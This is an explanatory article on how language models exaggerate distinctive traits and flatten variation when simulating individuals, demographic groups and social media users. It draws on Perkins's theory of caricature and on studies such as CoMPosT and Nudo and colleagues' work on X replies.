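# Caricature and stereotype exaggeration when language models simulate specific people

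## What makes a simulation of a person a caricature?

Users can tell a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to respond as a particular person, such as a voter or a novelist, or as a group. The text or choice the model produces is a simulation, and the real person or group is its target. A simulation is a caricature when it is still recognisable as the target but exaggerates what sets the target apart.

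In an invented example of caricature, Ruth Hallam has sat on a town council for twelve years and is known for her campaign against parking charges and for the line that ends most of her speeches, "This town belongs to the people who live in it." A reporter asks her whether the council should close the library on Mondays to keep the mobile library van running. Hallam replies, "Yes, close it. Hardly anyone comes in on a Monday, and the van is all the farms have got. I'd look at it again in a year." A language model told to respond as Hallam answers the same question, "This town belongs to the people who live in it. The council found the money for parking meters fast enough, and now it can't find any for books? Residents are sick of paying more for less."

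Anyone in the town could tell who the second reply is meant to imitate. But it gives no answer on whether to close the library, and it leans towards the opposite of Hallam's view. The slogan and the parking meters, neither of which appears in her real answer, are signature features, meaning phrases, topics, symbols or stances that a target uses more often than other people do.

### How a model comes to answer as someone

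The persona is the description, history or name that users give a model to identify the target. The simplest persona is a bare name. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) simulates public figures, and its simplest instruction tells the model to speak as the named person and answer as that person would. The model then has only what it learned about the person in training, which may be nothing if the person is a town councillor. A biography adds facts, and samples of the target's own words also add manner and opinions. *InterviewSim* either places 100, 500 or 1,000 past interview exchanges before the new question or searches for the 100 past exchanges closest to it in meaning. For Hallam, that search would rank any remarks she had made on libraries above her speeches on parking.

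These methods change only the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the target's writing, which makes similar text more probable. Other methods fall in between. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, learn a list of 128 numbers from each person's posts, convert it into the form in which a model receives words, and put the result before the prompt of an unaltered model. Other researchers shift the model's internal state in a direction that raises or lowers a named trait, such as extraversion.

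Cho and Cheong object that a written profile can convey only what its author thought to record, and that a trait label does not distinguish between two people who are both high on extraversion. Both limits are relevant to caricature. Someone who has two lines to describe Hallam will probably write about parking and quote the slogan, because those set her apart from other people. The model then has little else to draw on when it answers a question about libraries.

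A richer persona can support a digital twin, which is a simulation of one real person built from detailed data about them. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a polling experiment in which every human respondent has an AI counterpart that answers the same survey. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) contrast such twins with coarse personas based on a few demographic questions, and note that firms already have much of the data needed for twins from customer records, loyalty programmes and repeat surveys.

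Market research is one of the main commercial uses. The pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health used 400,000 twins from the startup Simile to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Simile starts from conversational interviews with real people and has a partnership with the polling company Gallup to simulate the public's answers to policy questions, according to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*. Political campaigns are interested too. *It’s kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a tool under development for a British mayoral election that would suggest to canvassers which topics to raise on each street. Academic researchers can use twins to pretest a questionnaire or to put new questions to the participants of a finished study, two uses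 listed in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026). Developers of AI tutors and counsellors need simulated students and patients for their systems to practise on, which is the setting of *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

Most of these users want to know how the target would answer a question that nobody has asked the target yet. The simulated Hallam would work well enough as a character in a game, but it doesn't help a council that wants to know how the real Hallam will vote.

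### Perkins's two criteria

The definition of caricature used for language models comes from work on drawings. In *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition*, Perkins (1975) set out to explain how a deliberately inaccurate picture can still show us exactly who it is. His answer has two criteria. A caricature must exaggerate, and it must exaggerate the features that individuate its subject, meaning those that distinguish the subject from other people.

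Perkins defines exaggeration and individuation precisely. Both are relative to a norm on some scale, such as the population average for nose length. A drawing exaggerates when the subject's true measurement lies between the norm and the drawn measurement. This can go in either direction, so a weak chin becomes weaker. A norm individuates when people fall on both sides of it. A cartoonist who lengthens every nose is in effect using zero as the norm, and since every nose is longer than zero, the cartoonist exaggerates without caricaturing. Across a set of scales, a picture is a caricature when it exaggerates on some and is accurate on the rest.

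The same test works on text. Suppose the average councillor brings up parking in 2 answers out of 100 and Hallam does so in 20. A simulation that brings it up in 70 exaggerates, because her true figure lies between the average and the simulated one. A simulation that brings it up in 5 is too bland, because it keeps her tendency but moves it most of the way back to the average. A simulation can also exaggerate by leaving something out. If the average councillor quotes statistics in 30 answers out of 100 and Hallam in only 10, a simulated Hallam who never quotes them exaggerates that difference, though a reader is much less likely to notice.

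For simulations, individuation means how well a reader or a program can tell a simulation apart from simulations of other people, or from the default answer the model gives when the prompt names nobody in particular. Some individuation is necessary, since a text that nobody could tell from the default is hardly a simulation of Hallam. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) apply Perkins's criteria to language models and build a measure on them. They stress that individuation alone does not make a caricature, because people of different groups do hold different opinions on some topics. They argue that a simulation becomes a caricature when the persona's defining traits crowd out a meaningful response to the topic, as happened with the library question.

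Perkins does not require a caricature to be funny or to be a picture. A mimic's exaggerated voice counts, and so does a writer's parody of another writer's style. Whether a caricature must be deliberate is more contested. Fantelli (2024), in *Caricature, recognition, misrepresentation*, treats intentional modification as necessary for caricature. The definition for simulations has to drop that condition, because the builder of a digital twin is normally trying to be accurate.

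Which features count as distinctive also depends on the comparison population. Hallam's parking talk would not stand out among full-time campaigners against parking charges. Fantelli discusses a related objection, raised by Ross in 1974, that no single feature identifies anyone, so the "distinctive features" of a face turn out to be the whole face. But a feature can be distinctive without being enough to identify its owner. Plenty of councillors dislike parking charges, but Hallam is still distinctive because he mentions them ten times as often as the others do.

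Fantelli also argues that caricature does not in itself misrepresent. Part of the reasoning comes from Perkins, who holds that a caricature gives two descriptions at once, a false set of measurements and a true set of trends (her nose is long, though not *that* long), and that a viewer who knows the art form discounts the measurements. That may well be right about drawings, but a pollster counts simulated answers as measurements and has no convention to signal how much to discount them. Perkins also noticed that viewers who find a caricature true where they can check it tend to believe it where they cannot, and he points to Nazi drawings of Jews as a misuse of that trust. A campaign manager who recognizes Hallam's slogan in a simulated answer might trust the simulated opinion on the library for the same reason, although this extends Perkins's argument from faces to opinions.

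### Stereotype, under-dispersion, drift and error

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, applied to a member of it. If Hallam is seventy-four and built the council's website, a simulation that makes her baffled by computers has wrongly applied a stereotype about her age group. It is not a caricature by Perkins's test, because her technical skill is above the norm and the simulation puts it below, so it exaggerates nothing about her. The two are harder to tell apart when the target is a group, because whatever sets a group apart is already a generalisation about its members. Cheng and colleagues note that a caricature may depict a stereotype, but that the two remain distinct. Perkins warned that his definition cannot be extended to classes of people by simply swapping "class" for "individual".

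Under-dispersion means that simulated answers vary less than the real people's answers, so it can only be seen across a collection of answers. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that on a typical survey question, most of the available choices are picked by at least a modest number of people. A simulated public whose members all choose "somewhat agree" is under-dispersed even if none of them sounds exaggerated.

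Caricature differs from drift, in which a model slips out of its role over a long conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange. They partly blame the training that makes chatbots helpful and harmless, which also tends to make them upbeat. A caricature keeps the persona but exaggerates it, and can do so in its first sentence. A fix for drift could therefore make caricature worse.

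A simulation can also simply be wrong. If it puts Hallam in the wrong ward or gets her vote on last year's budget wrong, the error has no particular direction. Perkins calls the pictorial equivalent mere distortion. When many simulated answers are averaged, errors that scatter evenly around the truth tend to cancel. Exaggeration pushes the same way each time, so a larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more certain. One odd reply rarely shows which fault is present, because telling them apart requires a real answer from the target and a norm to compare it with.

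### Exaggerated and uniform at once

A simulation can be both exaggerated and too uniform, because exaggeration is about where its answers fall relative to a norm, while dispersion is about how much they vary. The simulated Hallam who mentions parking in 70 out of 100 answers may use nearly the same words each time.

In simulations of groups, caricature can be shown with simple arithmetic. Suppose five members of a residents' association and five shopkeepers rate their support for parking charges from 0 to 10. The residents answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the shopkeepers answer 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so the averages are 4 and 6. A model then simulates all ten people and answers 3 for every resident and 7 for every shopkeeper. The gap between the group averages has doubled from two points to four, and the disagreement within each group is gone.

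The spread across all ten people can hide this. Because the groups are the same size, overall variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) is the variance within groups plus the variance between their averages. For the real answers that is 5.2 plus 1, or 6.2. For the simulated answers it is 0 plus 4, so the whole sample correctly looks too uniform. If the model had answered 2 and 8 instead, the sum would have been 0 plus 9. An analyst who checked only the overall figure would then conclude that the simulated public was more varied than the real one, even though everyone within each simulated group gave the same answer.

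### Likeness and judgment

A persona-consistency score measures how well a simulation's output fits the persona or the simulation's own earlier statements. Abdulhai and colleagues get theirs from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge compares each line of the dialogue with the role description or with what the simulated speaker has already said.

Judgment fidelity is how well a simulation predicts the target's decisions and opinions, rather than their manner of speech. To measure it, researchers must test the simulation against held-out responses, which are the target's real answers or decisions that the simulator has not seen. Li and colleagues, for instance, build their simulations from the oldest 80 per cent of a person's interviews and test them on the most recent 20 per cent.

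A simulated reply can fit the persona and still differ from what the person would say. An LLM judge given only a description of Hallam as the councillor who fights parking charges and speaks up for residents would have no reason to mark down the simulated answer about the library, and might well score it higher than her real one. Comparing it with her held-out response would reveal the error, because she said yes. When developers raise a persona-consistency score, they may therefore be getting either a better prediction of what the person would judge or a more exaggerated likeness.

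## Do models caricature demographic groups, and how is that measured?

Researchers who simulate an individual often tell the model little more than the person's age, sex, race and politics, so if the model caricatures a group, it also caricatures the person. CoMPosT, a framework that Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure this. It is named after the four things that define a simulation: context (such as an online forum or an interview), model, persona and topic. The method compares a model's text only with other text from the same model. The lack of human data makes it cheap to run but is also its main weakness.

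### How CoMPosT scores a simulation

For example, a model might be given the prompt "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum" and write the comment. Two other prompts produce outputs to compare it with. The first replaces "nonbinary person" with "person" and produces the default-persona output, which is a comment about cars from nobody in particular. The second keeps the nonbinary person but leaves out cars, and it produces the default-topic output, which is a comment from a nonbinary person with no specified topic.

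To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier on 80 per cent of the embeddings to distinguish the nonbinary person's comments on cars from the default persona's. Its accuracy on the other 20 per cent is the individuation score. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, which means the persona has made no detectable difference and the text cannot be a caricature.

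To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues compare the default-topic output with the default-persona output and list the words that are significantly more common in each. When the persona was a nonbinary person and the topic was how to dress for a funeral, the persona's words included "gender", "identity" and "society", and the topic's words included "funeral", "colors" and "deceased". The researchers represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it, average these embeddings within each list, and subtract the topic's average from the persona's. This gives an axis that runs from talk about the topic to talk typical of the persona.

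The cosine of the angle between a comment's embedding and this axis shows which way the comment leans. It is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Some personas lie closer to some topics to begin with, so Cheng and colleagues rescale the average cosine:

exaggeration = (s − p) / (t − p)

Here *s* is the average cosine for the simulation they are scoring, *p* is the average for the default-persona output, and *t* is the average for the default-topic output.

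Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's ordinary comments on cars average −0.30 and the comments it writes as a nonbinary person with no set topic average 0.50. If its comments on cars as a nonbinary person average 0.30, the score is (0.30 + 0.30) / (0.50 + 0.30), or 0.75. This places them three quarters of the way from the ordinary comments on cars to the persona's comments with no set topic. If they averaged −0.10 instead, the score would be 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and they would be closer to the ordinary comments on cars.

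### What GPT-4 did in 2023

Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4, then the leading model. They used 15 personas, covering five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and a plain "person". In the forum setting, the personas commented on 30 pairs of topics, with one general and one specific topic in each pair. Half the pairs came from the how-to site WikiHow and half from ProCon.org, which lists controversial debates. In the interview setting, the personas answered 30 contentious questions from Pew surveys, with the answer options removed. GPT-4 produced 100 outputs for every combination of persona and topic or question.

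The classifier could tell every persona from the default more often than chance. In interviews, its average accuracy was above 0.95 for all of them, so individuation did little to distinguish the personas from one another, and that comparison depended on the exaggeration score. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. The top five in interviews were the same, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona.

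The comments make the scores plausible. The simulated nonbinary person, writing about how to read guitar music, called learning it an empowering way to go beyond the limits of gender and praised guitarists for being accepting. The simulated man said the step-by-step guide had helped. On cars, the nonbinary person wanted a gender-neutral design, while the man said he had bought a Ford Mustang and liked the sound system.

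General topics produced more caricature than specific ones. The five topics with the most caricature were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. To test this pattern, Cheng and colleagues wrote health topics at five levels of detail. The vaguest was the single word "health", and one of the most specific was about the best thing you ever did for your mental health during a very dark period. Scores fell as the topics became more specific, probably because a one-word topic gives the model almost nothing to respond to, so the persona is the most informative part of the prompt. Uncontroversial topics also scored higher than controversial ones, perhaps because a debate topic comes with arguments for the model to repeat.

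Cheng and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use specific topics. That is sensible, but a lower score means only that the reply stays closer to the topic. The model could still give a detailed, relevant answer on mental health that the person would never give.

The "woman" persona scored low even though its text was full of stereotypes. When given no topic, the simulated woman wrote things like a glowing review of a vacuum cleaner. When Cheng and colleagues built the axis for a woman writing about holidays and traditions, the persona's words therefore included "vacuum", "cleaner", "skin" and "suction". A comment about holidays would need words like these to score high. A comment that cast the woman as the family's cook would score low despite the obvious stereotype, because it would use the vocabulary of holidays. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catalogue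 stereotypes and that a simulation can pass their test and still contain them.

### What happens when real people answer too

Perkins's test for exaggeration requires a true measurement of the subject, which CoMPosT does not have. If nonbinary drivers really wrote mostly about gender-neutral design, GPT-4's comments would be accurate but still get the same high scores.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people directly in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023,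 including GPT-4, gave 100 free-text answers to each question for each identity.

Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with two sets of human answers. They count blind people as misportrayed, for example, if a simulated blind person's answers are more like sighted people's imitations than like blind people's own answers. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". As with Hallam's parking meters, the model answered an unrelated question by focusing on the most recognisable fact about the speaker.

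Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity on the question of what it is like to belong to the group, using six measures of similarity on each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the count out of 48 was 32 for nonbinary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. On annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, the persona hardly changed the answers and the effect disappeared.

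These counts measure how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. A resemblance to outsiders doesn't prove exaggeration either, since outsiders can also underestimate what sets a group apart. But Wang and colleagues' explanation fits what CoMPosT found. Web text rarely identifies its author, and text containing the words "a blind person" is often about blind people and may well be by somebody sighted. A model that learns from such text learns what people say about the group.

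This would also explain why names helped. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not on every model. People's writing is more likely to appear beside their names than beside a label for their group. This is useful for simulating individuals, because a real person's persona can include their name.

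The models also flattened the groups, giving answers that varied less than the participants' on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When Wang and colleagues sorted the free text into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover about three of them. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not fix this, because GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

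### Self-descriptions from newer models

Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will not easily avoid these faults, because they come from training a model to predict the most likely web text. Re-running CoMPosT on newer models would be one way to check this. *Shachi* (2025), which presents a software framework for simulating groups of interacting agents, re-runs CoMPosT, but on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older than GPT-4. Other researchers have tested newer models with other measures.

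Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. They counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. The nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas fared worst, with more marked words and less variety. All three had also been among CoMPosT's highest scorers. Although every prompt was in English, the models switched to another language in up to 10.5 per cent of texts for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other racial groups.

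Larger models did not stereotype less. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most stereotyped personas, and the much smaller OLMo-2-7B produced the least. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Personas contained fewer marked words when Lutz and colleagues used a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia") or presented the person's details as answers in an interview. Two teams can therefore get quite different results from the same model if they word their prompts differently.

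Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, come closest to testing what happens when a model simulates a specific person. They collected self-descriptions from 126 real people, then gave each person's demographic details to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 and had the models answer the same six questions. People of every race wrote about much the same things, and "work", "life", "people" and "family" were among their most characteristic words. The models wrote about "heritage" and "resilience", and gave Hispanic personas an "abuela" (grandmother). They did so even when the prompt also gave the person's age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. The simulated Hispanic texts were also more positive than the real ones, which makes the stereotyping easy to miss. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier rated the simulated texts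 at 0.81 on average and the real ones at 0.48.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report a "novelty" score, which they interpret as the difference between racial groups. It was 0.314 to 0.453 for the models, depending on how much the prompt included, and 0.105 for people. But the score is the gap between how varied a group's texts are and how varied all the texts are together, so a group can score high just because its members sound alike. The simulated texts were in fact more alike, with separate diversity scores of 1.621 to 1.713 against 1.910 for people. The prompts also named each person's race, while the participants were simply asked to describe themselves. Some of the "heritage" may come from naming race in the prompt, though people normally prompt these models that way.

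### Groups do differ

A persona should change a model's answer, since conservatives and liberals disagree about many issues. The test for caricature is whether the persona changes the answer more than group membership does among real people.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measure this with the share of variance that group membership explains. In the earlier example of the residents' association and the shopkeepers, the variance between the groups was 1 out of a total of 6.2, so membership explained 16 per cent of the variance in the real answers. In the simulation it was 4 out of 4, or 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index is the simulated share minus the real share.

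They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models against the US General Social Survey and World Values Survey data from 63 countries. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' simulated responses. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation among real Americans and up to about 67 per cent in the simulations.

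Those are extreme cases. Excluding one model that mostly gave unusable answers, the median index ranges from about 3 to 14 percentage points across models, surveys and prompt formats. But the excess is nearly always in the same direction, and it affects decisions. Sonnet's typical gap between groups was more than twice the real one. Anyone who used Sonnet to find the group with the strongest view would have picked the wrong one in half of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. When the models had to give a probability for each answer, Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku on both surveys.

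The newest results are no better. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The table shows the results on a survey about climate, taxes, veterans' care and other policies, and a value of 1 would match the real respondents.

| Simulated figure divided by real figure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
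|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The models exaggerate the differences between the parties and understate the differences within each party, as in the example of the residents and shopkeepers. GPT-6.1-Sol did this the most, but it took only this one survey and answered all the questions for each persona in a single response, which may have made its answers more consistent. The two smaller models showed the same pattern on two other surveys.

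Telling a model that real people hold mixed views, or giving it a longer life story, makes its answers follow the party line less closely. Bang and colleagues found that on Qwen this happens largely because the answers become more random. Real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart crossed the midpoint of the scale 8.1 per cent of the time, while simulated respondents with these remedies crossed it about twice as often. A simulated individual who no longer follows the party line may therefore have no settled view.

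*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) finds that personas can also polarise simulated social networks. It attributes this mainly to the internal instructions in the persona rather than to the demographic label alone, so the instructions someone writes for an individual's persona can add to the exaggeration.

### Evidence of the opposite fault

Some studies find that simulated groups differ too little. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that, with ordinary prompts, replacing a simulated respondent's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and these changes did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the real group. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that, across website ratings, survey answers and moral decisions, models often produce very similar simulations of groups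 that differ substantially in real life.

Differences in how detailed the personas are may explain part of the conflict. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, and divided the result by the same figure for real people. When the persona gave only a country, the simulated differences were 184 to 501 per cent of the real ones. When it listed many personal attributes, they fell to 14 to 59 per cent. Part of that fall comes from the study's design, because the attributes came from the same pool for every country. The measure also ignores direction, so a simulation that swapped the answers of India and Germany could still score a perfect 100 per cent. Even so, the result shows that one model can caricature or flatten the same countries depending on the persona. The detailed personas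 usually did best on standard measures of accuracy, even though they erased most of the differences between countries.

The size of the distortion also depends on the attribute. *Readable, Faithful, Used* found the weakest effects for race, and in the surveys that Chen and Bang and their colleagues used, the largest distortions involve political views and party. But in self-descriptions, race has the largest effect. Race may change what a model writes about more than which survey option it picks, while politics changes the option. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and prompts.

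A demographic persona predicts an individual's answers poorly even when it is not a caricature. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 59 per cent of the time and the best model only tied with it. On the international survey, the table was right 39 per cent of the time and no model exceeded 28 per cent. If political views explain 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, two conservatives picked at random will differ about as much as a conservative and a liberal, so a model that answers from the label has almost no useful information about the individual.

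## What do models overdo when they reply as a real social media user?

Researchers can show a model what a person has written instead of giving it a demographic label. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* with people who argued about the 2024 US presidential election on X, formerly Twitter. They chose 1,186 users who had each posted at least 50 earlier tweets, and had models reply to the same tweets these users had answered. They could then compare each simulated reply with a real one, for 3,893 replies in all.

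Each model wrote with two personas. One contained only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). The other instead contained the user's account names, bio and 30 past tweets. The six models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its smaller Gemma 3, a large and a small model from Mistral, and DeepSeek's V3 and a small version of its V2.

When models had a user's past tweets, their simulations resembled the user more closely in some ways and overshot in others. Nudo and colleagues call the overshoot "generative exaggeration", a model's tendency to amplify a user's most noticeable traits beyond their level in the user's real behaviour.

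### Taking sides more often than the users

Nudo and colleagues used a classifier to label every reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. They had also run the classifier on each user's earlier tweets, scored those tweets −1, 1 or 0 respectively, and averaged the scores. Users who averaged above 0.25 counted as Republican, those below −0.25 as Democratic, and the rest as neutral.

When DeepSeek V3 was given only users' political leaning, about 45 per cent of its replies as Republican users were pro-Republican. That rose to 95 per cent when it was also given their bios and past tweets. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent. The bios and tweets helped the model identify which party someone supported, but they also led it to assign a party to users who mostly didn't support one.

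Real people took sides less often than the models did, so the 95 per cent is not the success it appears to be. Of the 3,893 real replies, 48 per cent were neutral. Given the users' history, DeepSeek V3 wrote neutral replies less than 8 per cent of the time. Four of the other models did so between 7 and 18 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 36 per cent of the time.

A simulated reply can also match the user's politics but get their response to the tweet wrong. In one of the paper's examples, somebody tweeted that people who refused to vote for Biden were putting democracy at risk. The real user replied, "You better wake up and think before you vote Biden", and warned of lost rights. Gemma 3, simulating that user, began with "Exactly!" and went on to call "Sleepy Joe" a menace. The simulated user agreed with a tweet that the real one was arguing against, and resorted to Trump's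 nickname for Biden. A check on party alone would still count the simulation as a match, because both replies oppose Biden.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but their reply counts make this less clear. The real users wrote 782 pro-Democratic replies and 1,234 pro-Republican ones. When given the users' history, every model wrote more than twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the users did, and fewer pro-Republican ones. The models may have exaggerated the Republicans' views while also portraying many neutral users as Democrats, but the totals don't show whether they did.

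### More consistent than the person

To compare simulations with people, Nudo and colleagues define a measure of ideological consistency. Let *C* be the user's side, which is 1 for a Republican, −1 for a Democrat and 0 for a neutral user, and let *s* be the label of a single reply on the same scale. Then:

loss = |*C* − *s*| / 2

consistency = 1 − average loss

For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply has a loss of 0, a neutral reply 0.5 and a pro-Democratic reply 1. Suppose 60 per cent of a user's replies are pro-Republican, 30 per cent are neutral and 10 per cent are pro-Democratic. The average loss is 0.3 × 0.5 plus 0.1 × 1, or 0.25, so the user's consistency is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If 95 per cent of the replies from a simulation of this user are pro-Republican and 5 per cent are neutral, its average loss is 0.025 and its consistency is 0.975.

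The simulation is therefore more consistent than the person. An accurate simulation would score 0.75. The score measures fit to a label and rises the more often replies display that label, so treating it as a grade would rank the simulation above the real user's own replies. Nudo and colleagues avoid this mistake by also scoring the real users, and they treat a value close to 1 as a sign of caricature. When given the users' history, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were most clearly more consistent than the partisans they imitated. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the real users.

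Matching the person's score isn't enough either. A Republican who supports the party in half of all replies and takes no side in the other half also scores 0.75. So does one who supports the Republicans in three quarters of replies and the Democrats in the rest. A simulation of one could therefore get the right score by behaving like another.

The scale is also narrower for neutral users. Any partisan reply has a loss of 0.5, whichever party it supports, so a simulation of a neutral user that takes sides every time still scores 0.5. The score therefore understates DeepSeek V3's fall from 71 to 13 per cent neutral replies, dropping only from about 0.86 to 0.57.

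### Hashtags, emojis and insults

Hashtags and emojis are easy to count, and in political posts on X they often show which side the user supports. Of the real users' pro-Democratic replies, 4 per cent had a hashtag and 13 per cent had an emoji. The table gives the corresponding percentages for the models' pro-Democratic replies.

| Model | Hashtag, leaning only | Hashtag, with history | Emoji, leaning only | Emoji, with history |
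|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 | 13 | 15 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 51 | 32 | 11 | 63 |
| Mistral (large) | 34 | 51 | 26 | 51 |
| Mistral (small) | 80 | 82 | 87 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83 | 71 | 39 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V2 (small) | 70 | 66 | 39 | 59 |

Almost every figure is far above the real one. The history increased emoji use in five of the six models but reduced hashtag use in four, so its effect was more mixed than Nudo and colleagues' summary suggests. Those four models apparently picked up on how rare hashtags were in the thirty tweets they saw, but they still used far too many.

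Part of the excess is a general habit that models show whichever user they imitate, rather than a caricature of that user. When given the users' history, DeepSeek V3 put hashtags in 28 per cent of its neutral replies, while real users did so about 1 per cent of the time.

The rainbow emoji, which many people associate with progressive politics, was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek V3's replies as in real ones, while the model's pro-Democratic replies were only about five times as likely to contain any emoji. This is closer to caricature than a general overuse of emojis, because the model most exaggerates a symbol associated with the group. Hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often as in real replies, but these ratios are uncertain because the real users wrote so few hashtags. Nudo and colleagues counted 27 in the 782 pro-Democratic replies and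 49 in the 1,234 pro-Republican ones, so the ratio for any single hashtag depends on a handful of tweets.

Nudo and colleagues measured insults and hostility with Perspective, a classifier that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. About 5 per cent of the real users' replies counted as toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when prompted with only a user's political leaning, but more when prompted with the user's past tweets, and Google's two models then exceeded the real users' rate. Nudo and colleagues suggest that hostile tweets in the prompt weaken the effect of a model's safety training.

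They also ranked each simulated reply's toxicity against the 30 past tweets in its prompt. A reply at least as toxic as 27 of the 30 is at the 90th percentile. If the simulated replies varied in toxicity as the users' past tweets did, their ranks would spread evenly and average about 50. For nearly all the models, the ranks centred above 50. Ranks for the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models tended towards the top of the range. Ranks for Google's models were spread fairly evenly except for a sharp peak at 100, where a reply was at least as toxic as all 30 tweets.

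This is a good test because it compares people with themselves, so a user who is always rude doesn't count as exaggerated. But Nudo and colleagues report the ranks only for simulated replies. People may well be ruder when they answer a political tweet than in their other tweets. If so, their real replies would also rank above 50.

The simulated replies also repeat themselves, although this is hard to notice in a small sample. The models' vocabulary was more varied than the users' over a few tweets but less varied over hundreds. When the larger Mistral model was given only a user's political leaning, its 841 pro-Democratic replies contained 1,927 different words out of 7,011, excluding common words such as "the". The users' 782 replies contained 3,039 out of 6,628. Adding the users' past tweets helped, and the smaller Mistral model then came closest to the users. The same 30 tweets could therefore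 make a simulation's vocabulary more realistic while making its politics less realistic.

### Weak points in the evidence

The political results depend on a classifier that labels a reply neutral unless it explicitly supports a side. A reply of "Sure he did" to a tweet praising Trump is hostile but names nobody, so the classifier would probably label it neutral. A simulated reply that ends in #MAGA is much easier to label. Some of the gap between 48 and 8 per cent neutral replies may therefore reflect how openly the replies declare a side. That would still be an exaggeration, but more of how people express their opinions than of the opinions themselves.

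The prompts may have added to the effect. Nudo and colleagues told the models to write no more than 100 characters, while a quarter of the real replies were 127 characters or longer. Such a short limit leaves no room for qualifications. In the prompt with the user's history, they also described the bio as a reflection of the user's ideology and told the model to let it guide tone and priorities. All the past tweets came from a collection about the election, so the model could not see what else the user posted about. They acknowledge that a broader history might have changed the results.

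They nevertheless suggest that the effects come from how models are trained and not from the prompt's design, although they used only one prompt for each condition and so could not rule the prompt out. They argue that a model learns to predict the next word by giving extra weight to slogans and party labels, because these are good clues to the surrounding text. They did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it, because a model's prediction error is lowest when the probabilities it gives to words match how often people use them. A model that made #MAGA ten times too likely would do worse in training.

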